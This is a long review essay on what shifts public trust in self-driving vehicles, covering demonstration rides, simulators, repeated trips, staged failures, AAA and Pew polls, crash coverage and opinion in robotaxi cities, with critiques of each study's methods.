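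Answers to the question about connected vehicles suggest that politeness does not fully explain the results. The hosts had developed that feature too, so passengers who only wanted to please them would have raised both ratings. Adding a comparison group still waiting to ride would not fully remove the effect of politeness, since people who haven't had their ride yet have less to be grateful for. Researchers could reduce it by having somebody unconnected with the vehicle collect the answers, preferably some weeks later. The teams in Guangzhou and Florida asked their last question on the day of the ride.

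Regression to the mean is a separate problem. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, so someone who gives an unusually low rating the first time will tend to give a higher one the second time, whatever happens in between. This can't explain the rise in the whole Florida sample, because the people who happened to rate too low at first are balanced by others who happened to rate too high. But it does affect groups selected by their first answers, such as the 81 people who began at "neutral", whom the Florida team examined separately to see which of them became more positive. Some of them would have chosen "agree" if they had simply been asked again. The problem would be worse if a company invited only sceptics for a ride and then reported how much their ratings had risen.

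Researchers could feasibly assign rides in self-driving vehicles at random. *When Innovation Meets Resistance* (2024), a trial that economists registered in Wuhan, randomly assigns people information about self-driving taxis, but not rides. In Singapore, thousands of people have taken free rides on a self-driving shuttle that the company Grab began offering to the public in 2026, according to SUTD. If more people want seats than a service like that can offer, a lottery would be a fair way to allocate them, and researchers could then survey the winners and the losers.

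### More trust, but not always more willingness to ride

In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) invited 300 students to ride as passengers in a Level 3 car, which drives itself but needs a human ready to take over. After the ride, the students trusted fully self-driving vehicles more and thought them more useful and easier to use, but were no more likely to say they intended to use one.

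In the study by Xu and colleagues, students who trusted the vehicles more tended to have a stronger intention to use them, but the ride raised trust without noticeably raising intention. Perhaps the increase in trust was too small to matter, or perhaps some students were inclined to trust the vehicles because they liked the idea of using them. A survey taken only after the ride would have shown the link between trust and intention, and could have wrongly suggested that raising trust would raise intention.

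Liu and Xu published another paper on field rides in 2020. Li and colleagues cite it with the 2018 study as work in which 300 students trusted the vehicle more after riding in it. Both papers may well cover the same students, in which case the later one adds no new riders to the evidence.

Rides in less automated cars can also change opinions about self-driving ones. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) took 27 people out in real traffic in a Level 2 car that could go for stretches with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and the participants' attitudes to autonomous vehicles improved. This is a little worrying, because a Level 2 car relies on a human to watch the road, so a good ride is partly due to that human.

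### Volunteers who already approve

SAE International, the engineering body that defined the six levels of driving automation, ran public demonstrations called Demo Days in several US cities over 18 months. People answered questions before and after a ride of about ten minutes on real roads, and 94% of them had never ridden in a highly automated vehicle before. *Familiarity Breeds Respect* (Visnic, 2019) reports that, across 1,395 surveys, 88% found no reason to change their positive view.

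If 88% of riders arrived with a positive view and left with it, the ride didn't win them over or put them off. The figure reflects who turns up for demonstrations. Visnic fairly calls the riders "early enthusiasts", but stretches the evidence by using their answers to show that "everyday people" respond to familiarity with respect.

Enthusiasts in a sample can also hide a real effect. Suppose nine out of ten riders start at 5 on a five-point scale and the tenth starts at 2. After the ride, the tenth moves up to 4, while the other nine cannot go any higher. The average rises only from 4.7 to 4.9, so a reader would conclude that riding has almost no effect, even though the one rider whose rating could rise went up by two points. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. To measure how riding affects doubters, researchers have to recruit them, ideally including some who give the same low rating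 on two separate days.

Large majorities of passengers in shuttle trials also tend to consider the vehicles safe. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* lists several such results, including a trial in Arlington, Texas, where 99% of passengers said they had felt safe, and one in Minnesota, where 96.4% of respondents had a positive attitude to the vehicles' safety. Most of the published reports give only simple tallies and don't describe the passengers.

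*Human factors, user requirements and user acceptance of ride sharing*, a review of research on shared self-driving vehicles, notes that real-world trials and online surveys sometimes give contradictory results on people's willingness to use them. It suggests this may be partly because online respondents have never encountered the vehicles. Self-selection could also produce the contradiction, since online panels include many people who would never choose to ride a shuttle in a trial.

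Some teams survey passengers only after the ride, so they have no earlier answers to compare. In *Evaluating the acceptance of autonomous vehicles in the future*, Madridano Carrasco, Palos Lorite and colleagues (2023) gave 27 volunteers a 600-metre lap of a technology park near Madrid, with an expert driver supervising and other traffic kept out of the car's way. All 27 said the experience had been positive, and 78% said they had expected it to be. However, they reported their expectations after the ride, and people tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened than they were.

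Of the 27 passengers, 26 said they had felt safe in the car, yet 11 said it scared them and 21 said they were worried about using this type of vehicle. These answers are compatible, because a passenger can feel safe at 30 km/h on an empty loop beside an expert and still fear meeting a lorry at a busy junction with nobody at the wheel. Organisers who ask only how safe people felt on the day will miss that fear.

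### Simulators

A simulator costs less than a test car and can't injure anyone. In *Drive Right*, Qiao, Sun and colleagues (2022) had 36 people use a simulator with a virtual-reality headset, steering wheel and pedals. Most were students at the University of Pennsylvania, and each received a $25 gift card. They travelled on a quiet rural road, through a city and on a motorway, and could hand control to the simulated car or take it back at any time. On a five-point scale, average trust rose from 3.12 to 3.60, perceived risk fell from 3.44 to 2.95, and intention to use or buy a self-driving vehicle rose from 3.63 to 3.98.

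The study had no comparison group. Between the two questionnaires, participants also watched a three-minute video on the levels of automation and heard a researcher explain what the simulated car could do. Qiao and colleagues chose a video they considered neutral, but without a group that saw only the video, the study can't show how much of any change in the answers came from the driving.

The gain in trust, 0.48 points, is 12% of the scale's range. The gain was also 12% on the Guangzhou trip, and 14% on the Florida ride. Different people answered different questions in the three studies, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a headset shifts ratings about as much as a real robotaxi does, perhaps because people learn much the same thing from both. The ratings may instead mostly reflect what the studies have in common, which is a friendly host, a new gadget and the same topic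 raised twice in an hour.

Simulators leave out most of what makes trust difficult. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator had no physical motion and did not make participants as alert as real traffic would. Nobody could get hurt in it, so although a headset can change what people believe about a vehicle, it can't test whether they would risk their safety on that belief. Participants could also take the wheel at any moment, which a robotaxi passenger can't. The simulated car did only what it was programmed to do, so it could show how a self-driving vehicle should behave but not how any particular company's vehicle does.

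### How a ride could change trust

A ride could affect trust in at least four ways, which lead to different predictions about what happens on the second, tenth and hundredth rides.

Riding in a self-driving vehicle corrects people's expectations, pleasantly surprising those who expected a jerky ride and disappointing those who expected perfect driving. Most of this correction should come on the first ride, when expectations are least accurate. In the think-aloud study, Wang and colleagues found that trust fell mainly when the car did something passengers had not expected, such as failing to slow down on a hill or changing lanes for no obvious reason. Trust stayed steady when passengers knew what to expect. Knowing beforehand that the cars operate only in restricted areas made one passenger more comfortable.

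Passengers also infer that the vehicle is competent from watching it handle traffic. Trust gained this way should grow with each difficult situation the vehicle handles, and barely at all on an empty road. In Guangzhou, 21 passengers gave 31 reasons for a rise in trust, most often that the car drove smoothly and cautiously, kept its distance and gave way to pedestrians and cyclists. Several were reassured when a motorcycle or another road user appeared on the car's screen, because this showed that the car had detected it.

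However, passengers are not expert judges. One saw the car stop and then choose the far-right lane, and concluded that it "must have gone through a lot of calculations". Another watched it wait behind a stationary vehicle and called it stupid. Neither could see why the car acted as it did. A smooth trip is also very weak evidence of how often a vehicle crashes, because even a vehicle that drives poorly would complete most trips without a crash.

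Habituation may also explain some of the gain, since alarm fades with repetition even if the passenger learns nothing. A passenger's heart may race the first time the wheel turns by itself but not the fifth. *Road tests of self-driving vehicles* (2019), which also used a field ride, found that feelings influenced people's intention to use the vehicles and their acceptance of road tests more than reasoning did, so a change in feeling alone could affect the ratings. Fears that fade through repetition often partly return after a break, so a survey a month later would help show how much of the gain was habituation. None of the studies described in detail here included one.

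The excitement of a first ride in a self-driving vehicle probably raises passengers' ratings. Once the novelty wears off, they may judge it as they would an ordinary taxi and start to notice the wait, the price and the detours. If so, questionnaires given right after a first ride will measure passengers' opinions when they are close to their most favorable.

### More trips or longer ones?

A series of rides can begin to separate these four explanations, which a single ride can't do. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes five small trials that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover ran between 2016 and 2018. People rode alone around a test facility in a self-driving pod that had a radio and an emergency stop button and went no faster than about 6 mph. After each trip they got out and filled in a questionnaire about trust.

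In the first trial, 20 people took eight trips of about four minutes each, and their trust rose steadily. In the second, six people took 24 trips over three days. Their trust rose fastest during the first few trips and was still rising more slowly at the end. The fast early rise fits the idea that riders were correcting their expectations. The slower rise afterwards looks more like habituation, since the pod followed the same pre-set points each time and riders had little new to learn. There was no sign of a novelty effect wearing off, although three days may be too short for that. Six people is also a very small group, and they answered the same questionnaire 24 times, although its designers had told the team that they did not intend it for repeated use.

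In one trial, 20 people took four eight-minute trips and another 20 took eight four-minute trips, so both groups rode for 32 minutes in total. The group that took more, shorter trips reported more trust, and Proctor concludes that the number of trips matters more than their length.

Several short rides could plausibly build more trust than one long ride, because each trip involves a new decision to get in, a departure and a safe arrival. Eight safe arrivals may reassure people more than four, and the pauses between rides may give them time to calm down and think. If this is true, a city with a fixed budget for demonstration rides should offer residents several short rides rather than one long one.

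The results are weaker evidence than they seem that more trips build more trust. Proctor reports that trust rose by about the same amount in both groups and that the short-trip group was higher throughout. If more trips built more trust, the two groups should have started close together and the gap should have grown. A constant gap would appear if the short-trip group happened to contain more trusting people. The team assigned the groups to alternate days instead of drawing lots, and with 20 people in each, a chance difference is quite likely. The short-trip group also had twice as many breaks and filled in twice as many questionnaires. The idea deserves a larger trial that measures trust before anyone gets in.

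### After something goes wrong

Two of the Jaguar Land Rover trials included a staged failure. Halfway through one of nine short trips, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres from it and lost all power five seconds later. Passengers did not learn until the end of the trial that the wall was a fabric sheet with empty space behind it and that the team had programmed the stop.

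One group of 25 people experienced the failure on their fifth trip. Their trust dropped sharply but recovered at once, and by the seventh trip it was higher than just before the failure. A second group of 25 experienced the failure on their first trip. Their trust fell by about the same amount but took six or seven more trips to return to its starting level. After nine trips, the two groups reported the same level of trust.

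The late group needed only four good trips after the failure to reach that level, while the early group needed eight. Proctor suggests that people who had already seen the pod work well could treat the failure as a momentary glitch. People who experienced the failure first had no record of good trips to compare it with, so they could not tell whether the pod always drove at walls. This explanation fits the idea of corrected expectations and earlier research Proctor cites, in which people who knew a system's limits in advance lost less trust when it made a mistake. Similarly, some passengers in Guangzhou said that sudden manoeuvres had not affected their trust because they expected robotaxis to drive that way.

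These results are more hopeful than Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, in which people who had seen a statistical model make errors were less willing to use it. But the conditions favoured a recovery of trust. The pod was slow, it stopped in time, and nobody got hurt. Most importantly, the passengers had agreed to nine trips, so they kept riding. A robotaxi customer who is frightened on a first ride can choose not to take another. If trust recovers only through more riding, the people who lose the most trust may be the least likely to regain it.

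### What repeat riders notice

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 29, who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months. Some had ridden once or twice, and others dozens of times. Their accounts show what people pay attention to once the vehicles are no longer new, but can't show how much trust changed.

Vague fears seem to fade as people take more rides. A man who had taken more than 100 rides had worried at first that the car might run out of power or lose its signal. Neither happened, and he gradually felt "more at ease". A woman who had taken 20 to 30 rides said that the cars kept to a sensible speed and always yielded to pedestrians, but that she watched the road more than she would with a human driver.

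More specific complaints take their place. A woman who had taken 67 rides had learned to book early, because a promised five-minute wait could turn into ten. She noticed her discounts shrinking, and she thought the cars could detect a pedestrian but not tell whether the person meant to cross. A man who had taken eight or nine rides had been in a car that put on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road because of a bag. On another trip, his robotaxi met a second one at a turn, and by his estimate each waited ten or twenty minutes for the other to move. He still uses robotaxis, but not around a lot of pedestrians or in heavy traffic, where he is afraid of getting stuck.

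One rider's trust has become conditional, which a single rating from 1 to 7 would not show. He might give the same number as before his first ride, but he now has a much better idea of when to book one. A woman who had taken five rides trusted the cars less in the rain, and another who had taken 67 worried that the cars might not recognise things in the dark.

Deng and He also took 22 rides themselves. On one, the car slowed to a crawl for no apparent reason. Deng panicked and wanted to get out, but could not see an emergency button. She eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had happened. The people they interviewed also wanted an explanation most when the car braked hard or stood still for a long time. Passengers who learn that the car braked for a cyclist may count the event in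 its favour, but without an explanation they can judge the car only by the jolt.

The interviews leave out people who tried a robotaxi once, disliked it and had stayed away for more than six months. But not everyone interviewed began as an enthusiast. Many first rode because it was cheap, and one woman said she paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would cost about 30 by taxi. Passengers who come for the price are better subjects for studying how riding affects trust than people who sign up for a demonstration. A researcher would learn a good deal by questioning them before their first discounted trip and again after their tenth.

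## What news, crashes and safety messages do to trust

Batur and Pendyala found that most US adults have heard of self-driving vehicles but few have ridden in one. People who haven't ridden in one know about them largely through news reports, company announcements and other people's stories. More news can raise or lower trust, and two people who have both "heard a lot" may have heard opposite things.

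### AAA's yearly poll

AAA has regularly asked US drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. In January 2017, 78% said they would, the same share as a year earlier (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). The share fell to 63% in December 2017, then rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the death in Tempe (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). It was 55% in 2022 and 68% in 2023 (Automotive Fleet, *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*), 66% in 2024 (CollisionWeek, 2024, *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists*) and 61% in 2025 (InsideEVs).

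The last column below leaves out the people who were unsure. Asterisks mark figures worked out by subtraction.

| Poll | Afraid | Would trust it | Unsure | Afraid, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
| January 2019 | 71% | – | – | – |
| January 2020 | 60%* | 12% | 28% | 83% |
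| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 30%* | 79% |
| January 2023 | 68% | – | – | – |
| January 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | 82% |

AAA polled by telephone until 2019, then switched to a panel whose members mostly answer online. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that the results are "not directly comparable" with earlier ones. In the telephone polls, 4% of drivers were unsure in 2017 (AAA, 2017) and 7% in April 2018. From 2020 on, a quarter or more were unsure. People probably find it easier to pick "unsure" from a list on a screen than to volunteer it to an interviewer.

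Fear fell from 78% to 61% over eight years, but among drivers who took a side, it was 80% at the start and 82% at the end. Much of the drop may therefore come from people who would once have told an interviewer they were afraid and who now tick "unsure", rather than from growing familiarity.

The wording may have changed too. AAA described its 2017 poll as asking about riding in "a self-driving car", while AAA's *Automated Vehicle Survey* (2019) refers to "a fully self-driving vehicle". These are AAA's summaries, and the questions themselves may have changed less. A related question, about sharing the road with self-driving cars, did change. In January 2017, 54% of drivers said they would feel less safe doing so while driving an ordinary car. In April 2018, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe doing so while walking or cycling. The nine-point difference might be due entirely to the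 switch from drivers to pedestrians and cyclists, rather than to the Tempe crash.

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of US adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable. A person can be uncomfortable without being afraid, so Pew's 71% doesn't show that fear has risen since AAA's 61%.

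### Before and after Tempe

According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*, AAA conducted its phone poll on 5–8 April 2018, about three weeks after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars had risen ten points since December. Two polls of this size can differ by five or six points through chance alone, so opinion probably did change. AAA - The Auto Club Group's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributes the change to "high profile incidents", which is plausible given the timing.

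However, fear had fallen by fifteen points during 2017 without any event as prominent as the Tempe crash to explain it, so the crash may not account for all of the ten-point rise that followed. Even three weeks after the crash, the first in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, fewer drivers were afraid than in January 2017.

The December poll is the baseline in every account of how the Tempe crash affected public fear. If it recorded unusually low fear, the next poll would have shown a rise even without the crash. The figures for Millennials give some reason to suspect this. The Auto Club Group was surprised that their fear had jumped from 49% to 64%, the largest increase of any generation. But AAA had put it at 73% in January 2017, so it had dropped 24 points before it rose 15. Millennials were also only a fraction of a sample of about a thousand, so their figures vary more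 by chance than the national ones.

A change in opinion between two polls may also reflect other events that happened between them. Five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla driver using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was killed in a crash in California. To isolate the effect of one crash, researchers would need to know how opinion would have changed without it. They can get close when a crash happens during a survey by comparing people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after, because which day someone answered is largely luck.

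It is just as uncertain whether the effect lasted. Fear was still at 71% in January 2019, and AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) concludes that attitudes had "not rebounded". That may be right, but it may also be that December 2017 was the exception and opinion had returned to normal. Later results can't settle the question because AAA changed its method before the next poll.

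### Fear that doesn't follow the crashes

The largest rise in the series, 13 points, came between 2022 and 2023, and no single death stands out as the cause. Quartz attributed the poor opinion of early 2024 to crashes, especially those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary whose robotaxis had stalled and blocked traffic in San Francisco. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. But AAA had already recorded 68% in January 2023, nine months before that crash, and the figure was 66% in January 2024, three months after it.

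This doesn't prove that the Cruise crash had no effect. Fear might otherwise have fallen that year, and the crash couldn't raise the number of fearful people by frightening those who were already afraid. But it does show how easily a writer can link a poll result to the most memorable event of the period. Park, Kim and Moon (2025) make a similar link on a larger scale in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, pointing to a chart in which public fear and the number of reported accidents rise and fall together. With only a few yearly points, two unrelated series can do that by chance. A third factor, such as the number of test vehicles on the road, could also drive both.

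Some of the crashes that frighten people may not involve self-driving vehicles. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car without supervision. Someone who believes that is likely to count an Autopilot crash as a failure of self-driving, even though the driver was supposed to be in charge.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) gives a better record of the long-term trend. Every summer, the Foundation showed about 2,000 people a video explaining the levels of automation, then asked the same questions as in other years. It counted only drivers who said they understood at least some of the video. Over the six years, more drivers came to trust Level 2 driver assistance to make crashes less likely, but fewer trusted Levels 4 and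 5 to do so. Drivers also became more comfortable with fully automated trains and less comfortable with robotaxis.

Opinion of the trains and the driver assistance did not fall in the same way, so these drivers had not turned against automation in general. The Foundation suggests that news coverage may have shaped opinion, and mentions reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses, driving through active police scenes and making illegal U-turns. That would explain why opinion fell only for self-driving road vehicles. A simpler explanation would be that robotaxis were a pleasant idea in 2019 and a real service with faults by 2025. The survey can't separate the two explanations because the Foundation did not ask people what news they had seen.

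By chance, 316 of the drivers answered both near the start and near the end of the period, and the Foundation compared which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. Of those who first chose Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level, and of those who first chose Level 0, 49% later chose a higher one. Regression to the mean would produce part of this movement towards the middle. Overall, 111 drivers moved down and 74 moved up, whereas random wavering would have moved about as many up as down. This is better evidence of a real decline than any pair of polls, although these 316 drivers may not be representative of the country.

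Bad news may reduce trust most among people with favourable views, if only because their trust starts higher. The Foundation found a clear decline in trust in Levels 4 and 5 among men and a similar one among people with a bachelor's degree, both of whom were keener than others on high automation. Park and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which news of a self-driving crash lowered trust most among users who had been positive, who then stopped posting praise. However, their silence is an ambiguous sign, because an enthusiast may keep quiet after a death out of tact.

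### Experiments with facts and videos

Experimenters can choose what each participant sees, while pollsters can't control what else is in the news. In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) randomly assigned 105 US drivers, recruited online, to a discouraging or an encouraging set of materials.

The discouraging set began with statistics saying that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for vehicles with human drivers. The statistics also said that self-driving vehicles have more injuries per accident, though less serious ones. People then watched real footage of a car that failed to detect an overturned lorry and hit it. The encouraging set began with the statement that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, which self-driving vehicles could prevent. Eight clips then showed cars handling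 dangerous moments, such as another vehicle merging into their lane.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups after the texts. After the videos, it differed by about 0.9 standard deviations, if the groups were of similar size, so the average person who saw the successes was more trusting than roughly four in five of those who saw the crash. The groups differed more in fear than in confidence. Average ratings for "afraid" were 5.57 after the crash and 3.64 after the successes, while ratings for "confident" were 4.04 and 5.06.

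The experiment can't show that footage changes people's trust and statistics don't, because Avetisian and colleagues used a different trust questionnaire at each stage. After the texts, they measured people's initial trust in automated driving. After the videos, they measured trust in a particular situation, and a person who has just watched a car drive into a lorry will give a low rating whatever they think of robotaxis in general. The discouraging text also included some reassurance about milder injuries. And with only about 50 people in each group, the results can't rule out that the texts had a real effect of up to half a standard deviation.

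Nobody watched a neutral video, so the crash may have lowered trust, the successes may have raised it, or both. People also answered within minutes of watching and were not given a later questionnaire, so the large gap in trust could have disappeared within a week.

Written messages shifted support slightly in Hurst and Sintov's experiment, but they described intentions and openness, not a safety record. A fair test of safety statistics would show one group real crash rates, another group footage and a third group nothing, then ask all three the same questions about trust that day and a month later.

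Safety statistics may also fail to address what bothers people. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans in which 53% were unwilling to use a robotaxi. Trust stayed limited even when respondents were asked to assume that the vehicles were completely safe. Some probably didn't accept that premise, and others may prefer a human driver for reasons unrelated to crash rates.

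In AAA's 2020 poll, 72% of Americans said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over when something went wrong, and 69% said they would feel safer with a human backup driver. Only 47% said the same about knowing that the car had passed rigorous testing. People predict their own feelings poorly, so the exact figures mean little, but the order suggests that many want a way to intervene more than they want better evidence. It is much harder for a robotaxi company to let passengers take over than to publish test results.

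### Why one crash can outweigh many safe miles

Psychologists have a few explanations for why a single crash might count for so much, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

The best-established explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recorded lists of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. A crash with a named victim and a video is similarly easier to recall than an uneventful trip, so people may overestimate how common crashes are.

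Judging risk by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic) would mislead people even if reporters covered every crash accurately, because readers hear about the number of crashes, not the rate per mile. Suppose one company's cars crash once per million miles and drive 10 million miles in a year, while another's crash once per two million miles and drive 40 million. The second company's cars are twice as safe, but they produce 20 crash stories to the first company's 10. As a safe service grows, people who follow the news will hear about more crashes.

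A separate idea, negativity, is that bad news changes trust more than good news of similar weight. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. The bad events had much larger effects than the good ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the students were only predicting changes in their own attitudes, and it is hard to say which piece of good news is equal in size to an accident. Still, the asymmetry makes sense for self-driving vehicles, since no single safe trip can rule out a kind of failure that one crash has shown to be possible.

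The third explanation is that people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same outcome. Liu, Du and Xu (2019) tested this in *Machines versus humans*, with five experiments in which 1,267 participants read descriptions of traffic accidents. People rated an accident as more serious when it involved a self-driving vehicle than an ordinary one. This held for injuries and deaths, and even when somebody else had caused the accident. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to people's existing bad feelings about self-driving vehicles. If they are right, familiarity could soften the reaction to a crash by improving those feelings beforehand.

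How much people blame a machine for a crash can depend on whether a human also made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars that were controlled jointly by a human and a machine and that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, people put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash resembles the second case, because an employee sat at the wheel to watch over the software. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has no human aboard to share the blame, so the public could react more strongly to a robotaxi death than it did to Herzberg's.

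The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest the same thing, but their participants saw the statistical model make errors. A newspaper reader has not seen the vehicle drive and relies on what a reporter chose to include.

### The same poll, told in different ways

Because AAA's poll numbers are public, readers can see how much a reporter's framing adds to them. In January 2024, 9% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, 66% were afraid and 25% were unsure. Quartz wrote that 91% of drivers "don't trust" the vehicles, which is accurate but groups the drivers who were unsure with those who were afraid. A year later, the share who would trust one had risen to 13%, and Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* called this "good news" for self-driving companies. With samples of this size, a four-point rise is barely more than chance could produce.

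AAA also frames its figures. Its 2019 headline rounded 71% up to "three in four", although "seven in ten" would have been closer. Korosec (2018) covered the December 2017 poll under the headline *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*, although the article reports that 20 million more drivers would trust one than a year earlier. Both statements are correct, but someone who reads only the headline would not learn that trust had increased.

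AAA says in *Many Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self Driving Vehicles* that much of the information people receive "has either been negative or overly hyped". It suggests this may contribute to people's fears, but it did not measure the coverage. Hype could damage trust by leading people to expect a car that never makes mistakes.

A news story about a single crash may include none of the practical information people want about self-driving cars. In 2020, AAA found that 57% of Americans wanted more information in news stories and other public sources about who is legally responsible for a crash, 51% about safety laws, 49% about hacking and 44% about how the cars work.

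Most of the Pittsburgh volunteers followed the subject of self-driving vehicles closely, but few adults in PAVE's national poll said they knew a lot about even the Tempe crash. By January 2025, 74% of US drivers had heard of robotaxis and 53% said they would not choose to ride in one, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Most people therefore seem to form their opinion from a headline or two, so the framing of those headlines matters more than the details in the articles.

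### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

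After Tempe, people learned at the same time that the vehicles could behave badly and that somebody had died, so AAA's series doesn't separate the effects of the two on trust. The California episode could help to do so, because it involved bad behaviour and an official penalty but no victim. If trust falls noticeably anyway, people are reacting to more than vivid injuries.

Polls from before the restriction provide a baseline. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight publics, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The press was covering that poll by 12 November, so YouGov probably finished its interviews before the restriction. For the United States, Pew's February survey is a more useful baseline because Pew could ask the same panel the same question again. Pew would still need to separate the restriction's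 effect from that of Waymo's nationwide pause, which followed almost immediately.

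## Opinion in places where self-driving vehicles operate

People in San Francisco or Phoenix can see robotaxis every day without ever booking one. If seeing them daily builds trust, opinion should improve across the whole city, including among the large majority who never ride. People in cities with robotaxis tend to view them more favourably than people elsewhere, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from seeing them, because the cities that companies chose for their launches were already unusual.

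### Cities with and without a service

Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports on an early 2026 survey of more than 3,000 US consumers, which compared people inside and outside Waymo's service areas.

| Share who... | Inside Waymo's areas | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| think robotaxis should be legal | 52% | 34% |
| would let their children ride in one (parents) | 30% | 12% |
| worry more about the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver (women) | 56% | 69% |

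Kothari calls this "a classic case of seeing is believing". But the survey was done only once, so people in the areas where Waymo operates may have been more favorable to self-driving vehicles from the start.

Riders alone probably don't account for the gap. Suppose 15% of people inside the areas and 3% outside them had ridden, and riders were 50 points more likely than non-riders to want robotaxis legal. Riding would then explain 6 of the 18 points (0.12 × 50). The other 12 would be a difference between non-riders inside and outside the areas, which could come from seeing the cars or from differences in who lives in those cities.

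The market-research firm GWI, in *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), found that 30% of Californians were very or extremely comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 17% of all Americans. Californians are about 12% of the population, so the figure for the rest of the country would be about 15%. However, many Californians live nowhere near a robotaxi. GWI also found that 44% of electric-vehicle owners were comfortable, and California has an unusually large number of them, which may explain part of the gap.

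GWI's figures also look high, since Bishop reports that only 7% of US adults in Pew's survey were that comfortable. A gap between two places is easier to interpret when one pollster asks the same question in both.

The University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the previous year, while 28% had used services such as Uber. Only 9% considered the vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. Living in a county with robotaxis has not persuaded most residents that the cars drive safely. But the county is much larger than Waymo's service area, and without an earlier survey, it is unclear whether the 9% is a rise or a fall.

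The same residents viewed the vehicles more favorably when USC asked about harassment and crime. On that question, 23% rated driverless services safe or very safe, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. The gap was wider among women (21% against 13%). If pollsters ask only whether robotaxis are "safe", the answers will combine these two opinions.

FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 36% of people in Austin, Texas, considered self-driving vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. The poll came from SAVE-US, a group that campaigns for stricter rules and whose director says the public is "overwhelmingly on our side", according to CBT News' *Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere (SAVE-US) launches national effort to put safety first*. The group's choice of questions could have lowered all three figures, but it is less likely to have created the gap between cities, because people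 in all three answered the same questions.

Robotaxis had also operated in Austin for longer than in Dallas or Houston. In January, Kothari listed Austin, but not the other two, among the cities where Waymo operated. This fits the idea that seeing the vehicles builds trust, although Austin also has a younger population and a large technology industry.

However, 73% of people in Austin said Tesla should not operate its Robotaxi service, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas. People who see several companies' cars may learn to tell them apart and come to trust one company less even as they trust the technology more.

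### San Francisco and Phoenix over several years

Unlike most places, San Francisco has polls that asked the same question at two dates. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support among the city's voters for letting driverless vehicles carry passengers rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF is a local political group that favours the vehicles, but it published its question, and the wording looks fair. The second poll had 802 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance can't explain a rise of 23 points.

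GrowSF also describes this as a 45-point surge in net support, from −7 to +38. Net support is the percentage of supporters minus the percentage of opponents, so it changes by two points when one percent of respondents switch sides.

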